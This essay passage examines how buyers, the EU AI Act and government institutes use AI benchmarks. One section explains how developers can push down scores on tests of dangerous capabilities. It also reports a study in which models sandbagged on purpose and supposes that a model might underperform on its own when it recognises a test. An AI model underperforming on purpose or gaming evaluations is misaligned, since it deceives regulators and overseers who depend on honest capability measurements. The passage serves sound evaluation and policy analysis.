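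An insurer that wants a model to draft replies to complaints could test several models on 100 past complaints. It would choose the complaints at random, because staff who pick them by hand tend to choose the memorable ones. Before seeing any output, the staff write down what an acceptable reply must contain, such as the right amount, the right deadline and no promise of anything the policy doesn't cover. Each model gets the same instructions, documents and time limit as in daily use. Someone then removes the models' names and shuffles the replies, and experienced staff mark each one as acceptable or not. The insurer also records what each reply cost.

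Such a test avoids several problems with public benchmarks. The complaints are private, so the models are unlikely to have trained on them, and no supplier has tuned a model for this test. The score also measures what the insurer wants to know, so its construct validity is in little doubt. The test's weakness is that it is small.

If two models each succeed on a share p of the tasks, and each takes n tasks, their scores must differ by about

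$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

to be told apart at the 95% level. This means that if the models were equally good, luck would produce so large a gap only about one time in 20. With 100 tasks and models near 70%, the standard error of each score is 4.6 points and that of the gap is 6.5 points, so the scores must differ by about 13 points. The last column assumes that one person takes an hour to mark each answer.

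| Tasks | Gap needed near 70% | Hours to mark two models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 points | 20 |
| 100 | 13 points | 200 |
| 400 | 6 points | 800 |
| 650 | 5 points | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 2,000 |

The formula treats the two scores as independent, as if each model had answered different questions. A firm can do better by giving both models the same tasks and looking only at those where one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose there are 20 such cases among the 100 complaints, and model A succeeds on 15 of them and model B on 5. A then leads by 10 points, and two equally good models would split the 20 at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would happen about 12% of the time. An insurer that finds no clear difference can buy the cheaper model.

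Many buyers can't afford this. Marking 200 answers, at an hour each and $50 an hour, costs $10,000, which is more than a small law office or a village school might spend on AI in several years. The developer may also replace the model a few months later, and the buyer then has to repeat the test. Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use may try ten questions, which is enough to notice a very bad model but not to tell which of two good ones is better. These buyers have to rely on public scores, although they are the least able to check them.

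Small buyers could share the cost of testing through a trade association, which could write one test for all its members and publish the results. But if thousands of firms bought whichever model ranked first, developers would have a reason to tune their models for that test, as they do for public benchmarks. The association would need to keep its questions secret and replace them regularly.

### Benchmarks in the EU's AI Act

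Governments, unlike mathematicians and customers, can attach legal duties to a result. The European Union's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators assess with technical methods that include benchmarks. Because that assessment can be difficult, regulators also presume that a model belongs in the class if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

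The amount of computing used to train a model is itself a proxy for its capability, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build equally good models with less computing. The European Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria that include benchmark results, the amount of training data and the number of users. It can change the threshold and add benchmarks as the technology changes. A company whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

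A company whose model is in the class must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The company runs most of these tests itself. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 also asks companies to define their own risk tiers based on what a model can do. The Commission's AI Office may run its own evaluations and demand access to a model, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

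The Act sets different rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once these rules apply, the systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their makers must state that level in the instructions. Legislators did not define "appropriate". They left much of that to technical standards, which committees write with help from industry, and told the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The people who write the standards may therefore decide what "good" means for an employer's software.

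### Testing bodies in the United States and Britain

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute run their own tests. In late 2024, under slightly different names, they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and how well the models' safeguards held up. The companies gave access voluntarily, and neither institute could forbid a launch. The British institute has also published Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so people who never deal with the government can adopt its choices about how to run a test.

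A government institute has no model to sell, so its testing avoids the commercial conflict of interest, but on some questions it can add a political one. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The American models generally did better. One of the measures was how often a model repeated what CAISI considered misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and the Chinese government would have judged those answers differently.

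### When a low score is worth more

Developers usually want high benchmark scores because they attract customers, but this incentive can reverse when a score triggers obligations. For example, a developer benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous skills if passing means the model needs expensive safeguards or cannot be sold yet.

AI companies have built such triggers into their own safety rules. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons or hacking must have adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI sets the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results.

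A developer could lower a score with the same choices that raise one:

| Choice | To raise a score | To lower a score |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Allow many and keep the best | Allow one |
| Harness | Provide good tools and plenty of time | Provide few tools and a short limit |
| Version | Report the strongest of several variants | Report an early or weak variant |
| Faulty tasks | Remove them | Count them as failures |
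| Refusals | Ask in a way that the model will accept | Count a refusal as inability |

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing each task in a hacking test, and strict safeguards apply from a score of 50%. With one attempt per task, it scores about 20% and the safeguards do not apply. With ten independent attempts, it would complete about 89% of the tasks at least once. The second figure better represents what a criminal who can keep trying could do with the model. The harness can affect the score as much as the number of attempts, as it did for GPT-4 on SWE-bench.

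A low score is easy to fake in other ways. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while performing normally on harmless ones. A model that recognises a test might do the same without instructions. In a similar case, US regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted.

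A customer should therefore ask whether a high coding score is real, but a regulator can usually trust a high score on a sound test of dangerous skills, because the developer had no reason to inflate it. A low score on such a test shows only that the model did not succeed under those conditions. To make a low score convincing, evaluators have to try as hard as a determined criminal would. They can use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, allow many attempts, and train it on similar tasks first. Zhang and colleagues used this training method to compare models fairly, and here it would reveal abilities that a developer had left unpractised.

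Regulators can also compare scores across abilities, because dangerous abilities often overlap with useful ones. A model that is excellent at programming, for example, will probably be good at some kinds of hacking. If a company announces a record score in programming and a poor one in hacking, somebody should ask whether it removed the dangerous material from the training data or didn't test very hard.

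Companies also have reasons to disclose what their models can do, so it doesn't follow that they routinely hide it. They like to boast about powerful models, and a company that understated a danger would suffer if people later got hurt. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model needed them, but said it could no longer rule this out. Under that rule, an unclear result leads to more safeguards, so a company no longer benefits from careless testing.

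### Which of the six decisions each group controls

| Decision | Mathematicians | Buyers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tasks | They write First Proof's problems but cannot keep companies away from open ones | They choose for their own tests | Institutes choose for their own tests; companies choose most tests under the AI Act |
| Defining a correct answer | Their journals decide what counts as an acceptable proof | They use their own standards | They can set legal thresholds but leave many details to standards committees |
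| Grading | They referee First Proof and journal papers | They grade if they can afford the staff | Institutes grade their own tests |
| Granting access to the questions | They control unpublished problems only | They decide, though a closed model's developer receives the questions | Institutes control their private tests |
| Publishing results | They publish First Proof's results and can only advise on companies' announcements | They can publish their own results | Institutes publish theirs; the EU can demand documents from companies |
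| Retiring the test | They replace First Proof's problems each round | They decide for their own tests | The Commission can change the benchmarks it uses |

Mathematicians have the least control over the test that AI companies care about most, which is solving open problems. They posed the problems and still decide which proofs enter the textbooks, but anyone can attempt a problem without their permission, and once it is solved it can't be used as a test again. They have objected to rushed announcements and private models, but so far they have only made requests. Individual buyers fully control their own tests but have almost no control over the public ones. They can complain when a launch announcement leaves out a competitor's score, but only a very large customer can require that score as a condition of the sale.

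Governments can compel companies to test and to disclose, although the American and British institutes' early agreements were voluntary. In the EU, the Commission has the legal power to check a company's result independently. Unless its staff can run the tests as well as the developer can, it will have to accept the developer's score and the developer's choices about the number of attempts, the tools and the time limits.
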